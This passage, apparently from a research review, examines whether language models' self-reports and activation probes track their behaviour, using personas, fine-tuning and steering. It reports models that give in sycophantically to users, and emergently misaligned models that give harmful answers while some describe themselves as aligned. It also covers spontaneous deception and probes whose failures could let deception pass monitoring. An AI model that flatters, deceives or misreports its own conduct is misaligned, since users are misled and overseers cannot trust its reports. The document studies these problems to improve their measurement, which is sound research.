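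When the questionnaire and the task are run in separate sessions, the task conversation mentions neither policy, so the same behaviour seems to be scored twice, once for its fit with each policy. Suppose the policies are independent judgement and deferring, and a model gives in 80% of the time under all settings. It scores 0.2 for independent judgement and 0.8 for deferring. If it endorses independent judgement more strongly in the questionnaire, its self-reports and behaviour scores correlate negatively. A model with identical answers that gives in only 20% of the time gets a positive correlation of the same size. Each correlation shows whether the model acts more in line with the policy it prefers, which is useful but is only one comparison per model. An average of −0.07 could result from strong correlations in opposite directions.

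The same scoring could explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues read it as a sign that models that intend more strongly to avoid bias show more of it, as sometimes happens when people try to suppress a prejudice. Suppose instead that a model always has a bias score of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and endorses unbiased judgement much more than quick, intuitive judgement. Its behaviour then scores 0.1 for fit with the unbiased policy and 0.9 for fit with the intuitive one, so the correlation is strongly negative even though its intentions don't affect its bias. The models' measured bias did change little between policies. When the researchers used differences in the raw bias scores instead, the correlation was weakly positive (0.16).

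Honesty is the trait whose correlation most clearly survives across sessions. However, its two policies, calibrated confidence and stable confidence, aren't opposites, so the two halves of the data are scored on different measures. A model could show a positive correlation because it prefers the policy whose measure it happens to score higher on. The average correlation is 0.53, but most of that comes from three models with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven others are at 0.15 or below. The researchers call honesty a provisional candidate for a common cause.

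A cleaner design would use one questionnaire wording and one behaviour score, and vary the disposition by other means, such as comparing different models. A regression that separates differences between models from changes within them gives partly different results from the same data.

### Personas in separate sessions

Critics could object that a model has no stable identity to report on when two conversations are matched by temperature, seed and system prompt. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced those settings with 30 character descriptions chosen for variety, and gave the model each character in both conversations.

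Personas made self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between sessions rose in 75% of the combinations of model and task, and by 0.14 on average across all of them. For openness on the Big Five questionnaire, it rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But agreement between self-report and behaviour hardly improved. For sycophancy, the correlation went from −0.07 to 0.09, with a confidence interval that still included zero, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38. In separate sessions, the positive correlation weakened in the two models that already had one, and no other model gained one.

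Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that weak matching between the conversations doesn't explain the missing agreement. Using personas addresses that objection for self-reports. The personas are less suitable for testing whether self-reports track sycophancy, because the researchers chose them for variety, not for how readily they would defer to others. On the specific questionnaire's scales, personas widened the spread of answers by only 12–27% on average, and the increase was not statistically significant. The result may therefore reflect too few relevant differences among the personas as well as a failure of self-report. A persona that targets one trait gives a more direct test.

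### An agreeable persona that changes only the self-report

Han and colleagues had already run such a test. They gave the twelve models either a default prompt or a persona with agreeable characteristics, written in three styles, and measured self-reports and sycophancy. They used logistic regression to predict whether a model had received the persona from these scores. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy.

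These coefficients describe how well a score predicts whether the model had the persona, not how much the persona changed the score. A self-report score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by $e^{3.95} \approx 52$. For sycophancy the multiplier is $e^{0.03} \approx 1.03$, so the behaviour score barely predicted the persona. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the self-report regression included all six traits at once and the behaviour regression included only one score. The sycophancy result also depended on how the researchers wrote the persona. Across the three styles, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The highest was statistically significant and corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

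A persona meant to raise self-regulation had a similar result. Self-reported self-regulation predicted whether a model had been given the persona, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9, but risk-taking did not. The persona was also fat-handed even in the self-reports, meaning that it affected traits other than its target. It was more strongly associated with conscientiousness than with self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness.

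Han and colleagues conclude that personas steer self-description without changing behaviour. At least three readings are compatible with what they observed:

- **The disposition did not change.** The persona altered only how the model described itself, and the task correctly showed no change in sycophancy.
- **The self-report is invalid.** The answers follow the wording of the prompt, and would not register a real change in the disposition.
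- **The task is insensitive.** The model did become more disposed to please, but the moral dilemmas failed to detect it.

The persona may not have changed the model's agreeableness, and the self-report may also be invalid. If agreeableness never changed, the experiment can't show whether the questionnaire would have detected a change. The increase in self-reported agreeableness can't be used to confirm that the persona worked, because that would assume the questionnaire is valid.

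### Measurements that would separate the readings

The easiest further check is to instruct models directly to adopt the user's opinion whenever the two disagree. If they still switched no more often, the task would be insensitive and the null result would mean little. The dilemmas would probably pass this check, because Kocielnik and colleagues used a similar task in which the rate of giving in ranged from almost zero to 55%, depending on the questionnaire in the conversation. But that only shows that the task can detect large changes. Instructions of graded strength would show how small a change it can detect.

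The task could also be sensitive to sycophancy and still be a poor test of an agreeable persona. In people, broad traits are only weakly related to specific behaviours, with a slope of 0.20. If agreeableness and conformity are related as weakly in models, raising agreeableness by one standard deviation would raise sycophancy by only 0.2 standard deviations. Raising agreeableness by two standard deviations would raise sycophancy by 0.4, not far above the highest of the three estimates. An agreeable character may also hold firm on a moral dilemma out of concern for the people in it.

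Researchers therefore need to measure other behaviour that agreeableness should affect, under the same persona. They could also use blind human ratings of the models' feedback on poor work here, if the ratings covered warmth as well as candour. If these ratings changed, the persona would have affected more than self-description, and the dilemmas would have missed that effect. If nothing changed across several tasks that pass the check with direct instructions, the disposition most likely stayed the same. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts alter both capabilities and safety, so they can affect behaviour on some tests.

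To find out whether the self-report is invalid, researchers have to change the models' behaviour without telling them how they behave. They could, for example, train the models further on examples of giving in, confirm the change with behavioural tests in separate conversations, and then give the questionnaire in a new one. If the models gave in far more often but described themselves as before, the questionnaire would have failed to detect a real change. If they also reported giving in more often, the questionnaire could be valid, and the persona would have been the wrong way to test it.

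Researchers can also use a persona unrelated to the trait as a control. Results from Song and colleagues suggest why this matters. They told seven models to answer as members of demographic groups, such as men, women, left-wing people or right-wing people, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. They measured values with questionnaires and with the probability each model assigned to prepared replies to everyday requests. They compared the patterns of change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. It averaged 0.60 for the longer questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies.

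Personas moved the reply measure by 0.37 relative to the spread of a model's scores across the ten values, compared with 0.67 for the questionnaire, so the reply measure was not simply insensitive. People's questionnaire scores also predicted which of the prepared replies they found closest to their own thinking, so the two methods have something in common.

Song and colleagues describe the changes in replies as directionally incoherent, because the similarity was −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one, and −0.69 for the right-wing persona and 0.65 for the left-wing one. But the replies may have changed in the same way under both personas in each pair. Real differences between men and women point in opposite directions, so a shared change would match one group and mismatch the other by about the same amount. Any persona might cause this change, whatever group it names. Comparing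 each persona with an irrelevant one, instead of with no persona, would remove the shared change and leave only what the persona's content contributed.

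## Studies that change traits by training or steering

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) changes a model without a persona prompt that the model could simply repeat when asked about itself. If the examples show a behaviour without naming it, and the researcher asks the model about itself in a new conversation, any change in its self-report must come from the training.

### Dispositions trained in by example

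Betley, Bao and colleagues used this design in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained some models to choose gambles over smaller but certain rewards, and others to write code with security flaws. They trained a third group to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a particular word without using it. The models could then describe what they had learned, although nobody had trained them to do so. For example, a model trained on insecure code can state that its code is insecure, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts.

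Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. Their questions named the trait but not the model's position on it, as in "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They trained the models by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small addition to them:

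$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. Even with the simplest possible version, a rank of 1 in a single layer, the models' self-descriptions matched their training in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about code, and 66% and 56% of answers about two target words in the game.

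Bozoukov and colleagues have evidence that training does not simply make a model readier to describe itself in alarming terms, because they could also produce the self-descriptions by steering with a direction taken from the training. Directions for insecure code led a model to call its code insecure in 76–87% of answers, compared with 18–22% for risk-taking directions. The insecure-code directions produced risk-seeking answers about 10% of the time.

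However, the success of a single direction also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve self-knowledge. If training adds a constant push towards risk to everything the model writes, the push will also affect its answer to "risk or safety?" Such a model might also describe other people as risk-seeking, so asking it about somebody else's preferences would be a useful control.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that models are less aware of their own behaviours when these appear only after a trigger, such as a certain phrase. This would make sense if self-awareness came from a constant push, since a behaviour that is usually switched off should have little effect on an ordinary conversation.

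### When self-reports follow the training

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful responses on unrelated subjects. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the worst of ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts, and asked the models questions such as whether they were aligned or misaligned, and good or evil.

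On scales from 0 to 1, the averages were as follows:

| | Original models | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-assessed misalignment | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-assessed misalignment | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, harmfulness and self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.79. The self-assessments clearly followed large changes in behaviour that no prompt had described. But the 15 versions come from three models and two kinds of training data, so the correlation is based on very few independent inductions.

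The table also allows a rough version of the earlier check that the ratio between the two shifts stays constant. The ratio is roughly constant for the code models, whose two scores rose by equal amounts and then fell by 0.15 and 0.13. In the trivia models, harmful training raised the scores by similar amounts, but corrective training lowered self-assessment by 0.48 and harmfulness by only 0.28. The corrected models therefore rated themselves much safer than their worst responses were. Part of this gap may come from scoring harmfulness by the worst of ten responses, which can remain harmful after typical responses have improved.

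### When behaviour and self-description separate

A study with a wider range of training data had a less favourable result. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

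The copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system 96–100% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet at least one response in ten was harmful on 97% of the questions for the security copy, 92% for the legal copy and 65% for the insecure-code copy, compared with 87–93% for the copies that identified as misaligned. A researcher who had trained only on financial, medical and sports advice would have concluded that self-reports track harmfulness well.

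The question format explains some of the contrast. On a graded self-assessment, the three copies that called themselves aligned still rose from 0.04 before training to 0.28–0.41, close to the 0.36 of Vaugrante and colleagues' code models. A forced choice can miss such a shift, because a model that moves from 0.04 to 0.35 may still choose "aligned" every time. But a second test also separated the two groups. Weckauff and colleagues showed copies one of their own harmful responses beside a harmless alternative and asked which was likelier. The insecure-code copy picked its own response only 14% of the time, compared with 99% for the financial-advice copy.

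Training may therefore teach a behaviour and a self-description separately. In every copy, the direction in the activations that predicted harmful behaviour was nearly orthogonal to the one that predicted self-assessment. This preliminary result fits the different effects of the six datasets, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour and the self-assessment have separate causes, since one disposition could affect two parts of a model.

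Weckauff and colleagues also point out that a model's self-reports can agree with its behaviour even if it has no access to its internal states. Training on reckless financial advice may strengthen a malicious character that the model learned from ordinary text, and the model can then answer questions about itself as that character would. On this account, the questionnaire could still be a valid measure of the character, because the character causes both the answers and the behaviour. The questionnaire would miss any harmful habit that developed without the character.

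Changing how a model describes itself can also change how it behaves. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports training the original GPT-4.1 on the self-reports of a misaligned copy. The newly trained model showed slightly higher rates of misalignment than that copy, mostly in its actions as an agent. The self-reports may have carried other traces of the misaligned model, so their content may not be the cause. Either way, a researcher who trains a model to give better self-reports has to measure its behaviour again afterwards.

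In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could improve predictions about the recorded behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other behaviours.

Blandfort and Pawar found that 12 models without such training, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, predicted their own behaviour poorly on nine evaluations. They asked each model, for example, how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many academic subjects. Predicted and actual rates correlated at only 0.04 on average, and at 0.16 when the question was about capable AI agents in general instead of the model itself. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject, which leaves no variance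 to correlate. A self-report can therefore respond to drastic retraining and still contain little information about a model's ordinary behaviour. These correlations compare situations for one model, so they don't show whether self-reports would rank the 12 models correctly.

### Side effects of training a trait

Training language models to be warmer also increases their sycophancy, which shows how hard it is to train one trait alone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and tested them on factual and medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

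Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief. The second figure reflects more than sycophancy, because the warm models would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. Subtracting the first figure from the second suggests that greater deference to the user added roughly 4 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

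- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Shorter replies.** Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only to 7.0 points.
- **Fine-tuning in general.** Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals.

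The cold-style control is the most useful for validation research because it shows that the content of the training mattered. It doesn't show that warmth alone caused the errors. The study's definition of warmth included validating language, and learning to validate users may make a model more likely to agree with them. If warmth itself makes models sycophantic, the extra sycophancy is a consequence of the trait. If the rewritten examples taught warmth and sycophancy separately, the training was fat-handed. In either case, a questionnaire that distinguishes the warm copies from the originals could be measuring warmth, sycophancy or both.

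Prompting three of the models to be warm reduced their accuracy less, and less consistently, than training did. Prompting and training can therefore have different side effects even when they target the same trait.

Training a model to have a trait can also change its activations in ways that have little to do with the trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 narrowly trained models. The researchers ran each model and its original version on random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Even on the first few words, the difference contained information about the training. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to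 words such as "stocks" and "investments".

A probe that distinguishes this model from the original might therefore detect financial content instead of risk-seeking. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes made the training less effective.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train behaviours into 61 models, then tested several tools for reading the models' activations. The results depended strongly on the training method, even after they controlled for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Adding examples of a behaviour to a model's normal post-training, which is closer to how real traits arise, often made the behaviour harder for the tools to find than training it in afterwards.

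*How to train your model organism*, by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), recommends checking that a model trained to have a particular trait has kept its general abilities and that its outputs and activations look natural. In the paper's experiments, training on pairs of better and worse responses left models closer to the original than training them to imitate examples did.

### How a trait direction works

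Steering is a more direct way to change a trait. Researchers usually begin with contrasting prompts, such as an instruction to flatter the user and an instruction to be candid. They run the model on the same questions under both instructions and average its activations over each set of replies. The trait direction is the difference between the averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}.$$

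The direction can serve as a probe or as a means of steering:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The score $s$ measures how far the activations $h$ lie along the direction, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure in *Persona vectors* (2025), so that it requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language as input. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use these vectors to monitor a model's character as well as control it.

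The method depends on the model following the prompts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used contrasting prompts for 240 traits and kept only traits for which enough prompt pairs changed the judged behaviour by at least 50 points out of 100. If a model refuses to act out a trait, there is no contrast from which to compute a direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a direction from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead, so failure to find a direction by prompting doesn't show that the model has none.

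Scores along directions built this way track the trait levels set by further prompting. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), an AI model wrote system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, and the probe scores rose linearly with the level. Steering can produce equally regular changes. In *PERSONA* (2026), the judged outgoingness of replies rose from 23 to 98 out of 100 as the steering coefficient increased.

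### Steering one feature and measuring behaviour

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tried to connect an internal representation of personality in one 8-billion-parameter model with its behaviour in particular situations and in broader social tasks. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each Big Five trait. Both reactions in a pair described the same situation, to avoid picking up differences in wording or subject. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features with only a few active at once, to find features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other.

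The researchers steered the model with each candidate feature and kept those that produced a clear, coherent change in the trait. They tested these features on new situations in which a user asks for advice and the model picks an option. The table gives the share of valid answers in which the model chose a high-trait option. For comparison, it includes results from a persona prompt for each end of the trait.

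| Trait | No change | Feature, down / up | Persona prompt, down / up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.21 / 0.57 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.62 |

All five features moved choices in the expected directions, but the whole range for openness was only 0.03. The feature moved neuroticism over a much wider range than the prompt did, but the prompt moved extraversion and openness more.

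Zhang and colleagues also steered with ordinary difference-in-means directions. For neuroticism, this raised the score to 0.93, but only 14% of responses were coherent and usable. A trait score computed from so few responses is weak evidence of how a more neurotic version of the model would behave. With the sparse feature, at least 94% of responses stayed valid.

The same features also affected performance on a test of social abilities. Raising agreeableness improved anger management compared with lowering it, but worsened performance on several tasks that required self-assertion. Raising neuroticism weakened rule-following and goal regulation. Zhang and colleagues match these patterns to findings about people. Predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence, because personality research is large enough that many patterns would match some finding, and because the neuroticism feature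 also improved the capacity for social warmth.

One internal change affected two quite different behavioural measures, which is evidence that the feature broadly influences this model's behaviour. This result doesn't show that existing models, or the same model on different occasions, differ along that feature.

### Steering a state and asking for a number

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi compare the two sources of variance directly. They used contrasting instructions to build probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models. Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9 and removed the question from the conversation afterwards.

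When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model along a probe's direction, its rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average shift between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points. The ratings therefore depend on something along those directions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that a self-report would change if the state it describes were different, which it calls grounding, and treats accuracy as a separate requirement.

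Without steering, the ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores. A difference of one standard deviation in the probe score, read during the reply before the question, went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

Asking the rating question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. Ratings agreed better with probe scores taken after the question than with those taken before it. But a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the state being rated in only 9 of 32 cases, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random.

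Martorell and Bianchi conclude that numeric self-reports are unreliable measures of a model's state before the question. Their evidence doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the probes are at fault. They validated the probes in two ways. Another model judged that steering changed the replies, and replies written under an instruction to be, for example, as happy as possible scored higher on the probes even after they removed the instruction. Both checks use manipulated variance, so they show that the probes respond to strong, deliberate changes, but not that they detect the smaller differences that arise in an ordinary conversation.

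Steered self-reports also need controls, because steering can disrupt answers in general. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), an unsteered model always answered "no" to an absurd question, but steering at one layer led it to answer "yes" 12–16% of the time. Martorell and Bianchi compared their probes with 20 random directions in the two smallest Llama models, and only four of the eight effects exceeded those of every random direction.

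### Why steering can succeed when natural differences lie elsewhere

A simple example shows how a direction can pass every test based on induction and still be a poor measure of natural differences. Suppose that a model's activations have just two components. One, $t$, reflects sycophancy, and the other, $q$, reflects compliance with an explicit instruction to play a part. An instruction to flatter raises $t$ by 1 and $q$ by 3 compared with an instruction to be candid. The trait direction, scaled to a length of 1, is then

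$$v = \frac{(1, 3)}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

A probe along $v$ separates new conversations with the two instructions very well, since their average scores differ by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. Steering along $v$ also works, because each unit of steering raises $t$ by about 0.32 and makes the model more sycophantic. But suppose that in conversations without such instructions, $t$ and $q$ vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's correlation with sycophancy is then only

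$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.32.$$

The probe mostly measures compliance. Neither testing it on more conversations with the same two instructions nor changing the topic would reveal this. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe for lies about geography that worked perfectly on lies about science and history, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the prompts. The lies were produced in the same way for all three topics.

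### From instructed to spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* tests whether a probe transfers to behaviour that nobody requested. Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B some scenarios with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and others with only an incentive to deceive. Another model classified the replies in the incentive scenarios as honest or deceptive. Because no instruction separates these honest and deceptive replies, the difference between them is closer to naturally occurring variance between models, though it still occurs within one model.

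Luikham computed separate directions for invented facts and for omitted ones. In both cases, the cosine similarity between the instructed and spontaneous directions was about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The instructed and spontaneous directions therefore partly overlap, but much of each is specific to its setting.

Probes trained on instructed deception were less accurate on spontaneous deception. They were always right on instructed cases, but the best of them reached 89% on spontaneous ones (50% is chance), compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. On the task of distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty, probes trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred much better, reaching 98% on instructed cases. Luikham suggests that they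 had to learn subtler signs, or that their noisier labels made them rely less on features of one setting.

The ranking was different for steering. Directions from instructed deception raised the average fabrication score in the incentive scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100, compared with 46 for directions from spontaneous deception. The spontaneous direction had a stronger effect on omission.

Steering worked best with a direction taken from the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to reply. A probe at that token predicted whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously with only 53% accuracy. A direction can therefore change a behaviour strongly even when it comes from a point where natural differences in that behaviour are almost undetectable. The results come from one model, but they are a counterexample to the assumption that successful steering validates a probe.

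Researchers can get some warning of poor transfer by comparing directions before they use a probe. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites evidence that the geometry of probe directions predicts how well probes transfer between domains. For sycophancy, researchers could compute one direction from instructions and another from ordinary conversations in which a model did or didn't give in. Low similarity between the two would be a reason to distrust the probe built from instructions, but that probe would need testing on uninstructed cases even if the similarity were high.

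### Comparing probe scores between models

Even a good probe doesn't directly show which of two models is more sycophantic. Models have different numbers of layers and activations, and training gives each its own internal coordinates. A score of 4 in one model and 0.4 in another may reflect only the scale of the activations. Let the probe score of model $m$ in conversation $i$ be

$$s_{mi} = a_m + b_m(\Theta_m + \delta_{mi}) + e_{mi},$$

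where $\Theta_m$ is the model's typical level of the trait, $\delta_{mi}$ is the deviation in that conversation and $e_{mi}$ is noise. The constants $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the zero point and unit of that model's probe, and nobody knows them.

A common solution is to standardise scores within each model by subtracting the model's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This suited Martorell and Bianchi's question about changes within conversations. But the average contains $\Theta_m$, so subtracting it gives every model a mean of zero and removes the difference that a comparison between models is meant to measure. Standardising also doesn't make the probes equally good. In *Don't Ask*, the gap between texts written to express opposite poles of a state ranged from 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations, depending on the model and the state.

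Reference texts partly solve this problem. A researcher could give every model the same very candid and very flattering replies to read, then place each model's own replies on a scale from 0 (the candid texts) to 1 (the flattering texts). If the candid texts score 10 in one model, the flattering texts score 20, and the model's own replies average 12, its position is 0.2. If another model's scores are 0.3 for the candid texts, 0.7 for the flattering texts and 0.6 for its own replies, its position is 0.75. This method keeps the difference between the models, but it assumes that each model's probe responds in the same way to text the model reads and text it writes, and that the reference texts mark the same two levels of sycophancy in each model.

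Copies of one model are easier to compare because they start from the same internal coordinates. Weckauff and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one of their fine-tuned copies worked well on the others. The traces on unrelated text suggest that training may still shift the zero point, so researchers should also compare the copies' scores on neutral text.

Outside researchers usually can't make these comparisons on closed models, because they can see only the models' text. Kocielnik and colleagues give this as the reason they did not look inside the models they studied, most of which were at the frontier. Developers can look inside their own models, and *Don't Ask* cites a comparison by Anthropic that found at most moderate correlations between its models' self-reported sentiment and emotion probes. Outside researchers who want behaviour, self-reports and probe scores from the same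 models have to use open-weight ones, and their results may not apply to the closed models that many people use.

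## Using both kinds of variance in one study

With open-weight models, a researcher can take all three kinds of measurement, and can both alter the models and compare them as they are. Doing both in one study is worthwhile because two measures can agree under one kind of variance and disagree under the other.

Suppose three models have the average scores below for sycophantic behaviour and self-reported sycophancy, on scales from 0 to 10. An experimenter makes each model less sycophantic, which lowers both its scores by 1 point, and then more sycophantic, which raises both to 1 point above the original.

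| | Average (behaviour, self-report) | Induced down | Induced up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (2, 8) | (1, 7) | (3, 9) |
| Model B | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | (6, 6) |
| Model C | (8, 2) | (7, 1) | (9, 3) |

For each one-point increase in behaviour, the self-report rises by one point within each model (a within-model slope of +1) but falls by one point across the three model averages (a between-model slope of −1).

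Pooling the six induced pairs gives a single correlation that describes neither pattern. The averages have a variance of 6 on each measure and a covariance of −6. The induced changes add 1 to each variance and 1 to the covariance, so

$$r = \frac{-6 + 1}{6 + 1} \approx -0.71.$$

If the induction had moved the scores by 2 instead of 1, it would have added 4 instead of 1, and the correlation would have been −0.20.

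Models like these could exist if the developers who train hardest against sycophancy also train their models to admit faults. Each self-report in the table equals behaviour plus a fixed offset, which is +6 for model A, 0 for B and −6 for C. A model's offset stays the same when the model changes, so its self-report tracks the change in behaviour. But the offsets differ between models, which makes comparing their self-reports misleading.

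The opposite could also happen. Suppose each developer trains its model on an accurate description of how sycophantic that model is. The self-reports would rank the models correctly, but if someone then made one of the models more sycophantic, that model might keep repeating the old description.

### Simpson's paradox and Molenaar's argument

The table is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses within the groups or individuals that make it up. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that psychologists are most likely to run into it when they use differences between people to draw conclusions about changes within a person. For instance, people with more testosterone might be more aggressive on average. That would be compatible with any result of giving someone testosterone, including a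 fall in aggression. To find out, Kievit and colleagues recommend intervening within individuals. (Experiments do suggest that testosterone increases aggression.)

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made the general argument using ergodicity, a concept he borrowed from thermodynamics. If a process is ergodic, following one individual for long enough gives the same statistics as observing many individuals at one moment. In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain that an ergodic process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and covariances don't change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these are the same for every individual.

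Stable individual differences violate the second condition. *The Disunity of Psychology as a Working Hypothesis* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2009) points out that if 20% of people have an IQ above 115, ergodicity would require every person to score above 115 on 20% of occasions. If models differ in a lasting disposition, they violate the condition too, so we can't assume that results from ranking models carry over to changes within a single model.

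Even when every individual responds in the same way, the pattern across people can be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a study in which each person becomes less anxious by the same amount after a drink, while people who drink more are more anxious than others. Both patterns occur because people have different average levels of drinking and anxiety.

Real data can also show such reversals. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of more than 4,000 young people doing a task in which they sometimes had to stop themselves from pressing a button. Associations between reaction time and brain activity differed widely depending on whether they were calculated between people or within each person, and some changed sign. This is the closest human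 parallel to comparing a probe with behaviour. However, part of the discrepancy may arise because the between-person analysis used the difference in activity between stopping and responding, while the within-person analysis used activity from trial to trial.

For two measures of one disposition, a weaker condition than ergodicity is enough to prevent a reversal. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues call it measurement invariance. It requires that the disposition affect the scores in the same way in every individual, and that differences in average scores come only from differences in the disposition. The offsets in the worked example violate measurement invariance.

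### Estimating the two slopes

A regression can estimate both slopes from the same data. Let $B_{mi}$ and $S_{mi}$ be the behaviour and self-report scores of model $m$ in condition $i$, and let $\bar{B}_m$ be the model's average behaviour score. Then

$$S_{mi} = \beta_0 + \beta_W (B_{mi} - \bar{B}_m) + \beta_B \bar{B}_m + u_m + e_{mi}.$$

- $\beta_0$ is the intercept, the self-report predicted for a model whose behaviour scores are all zero.
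- $\beta_W$ is the within-model slope. It is the expected change in a model's self-report when its behaviour rises by one point above its own average.
- $\beta_B$ is the between-model slope, the expected difference in average self-report between two models whose average behaviour differs by one point.
- $u_m$ is what remains of model $m$'s tendency to give high or low self-reports.
- $e_{mi}$ is the remaining variation between conditions.

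In the worked example, $\beta_W = 1$ and $\beta_B = -1$. The economist Yair Mundlak proposed an equivalent version in 1978, which uses the raw behaviour score:

$$S_{mi} = \beta_0 + \beta_W B_{mi} + \beta_C \bar{B}_m + u_m + e_{mi}, \qquad \beta_C = \beta_B - \beta_W.$$

In the example, $\beta_C$ is −2 because the offset falls by two points for every point of average behaviour. Testing whether $\beta_C$ is zero tests whether the two slopes are equal. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, recommend this test before fitting a single slope, which could otherwise be "an uninterpretable blend of two different processes".

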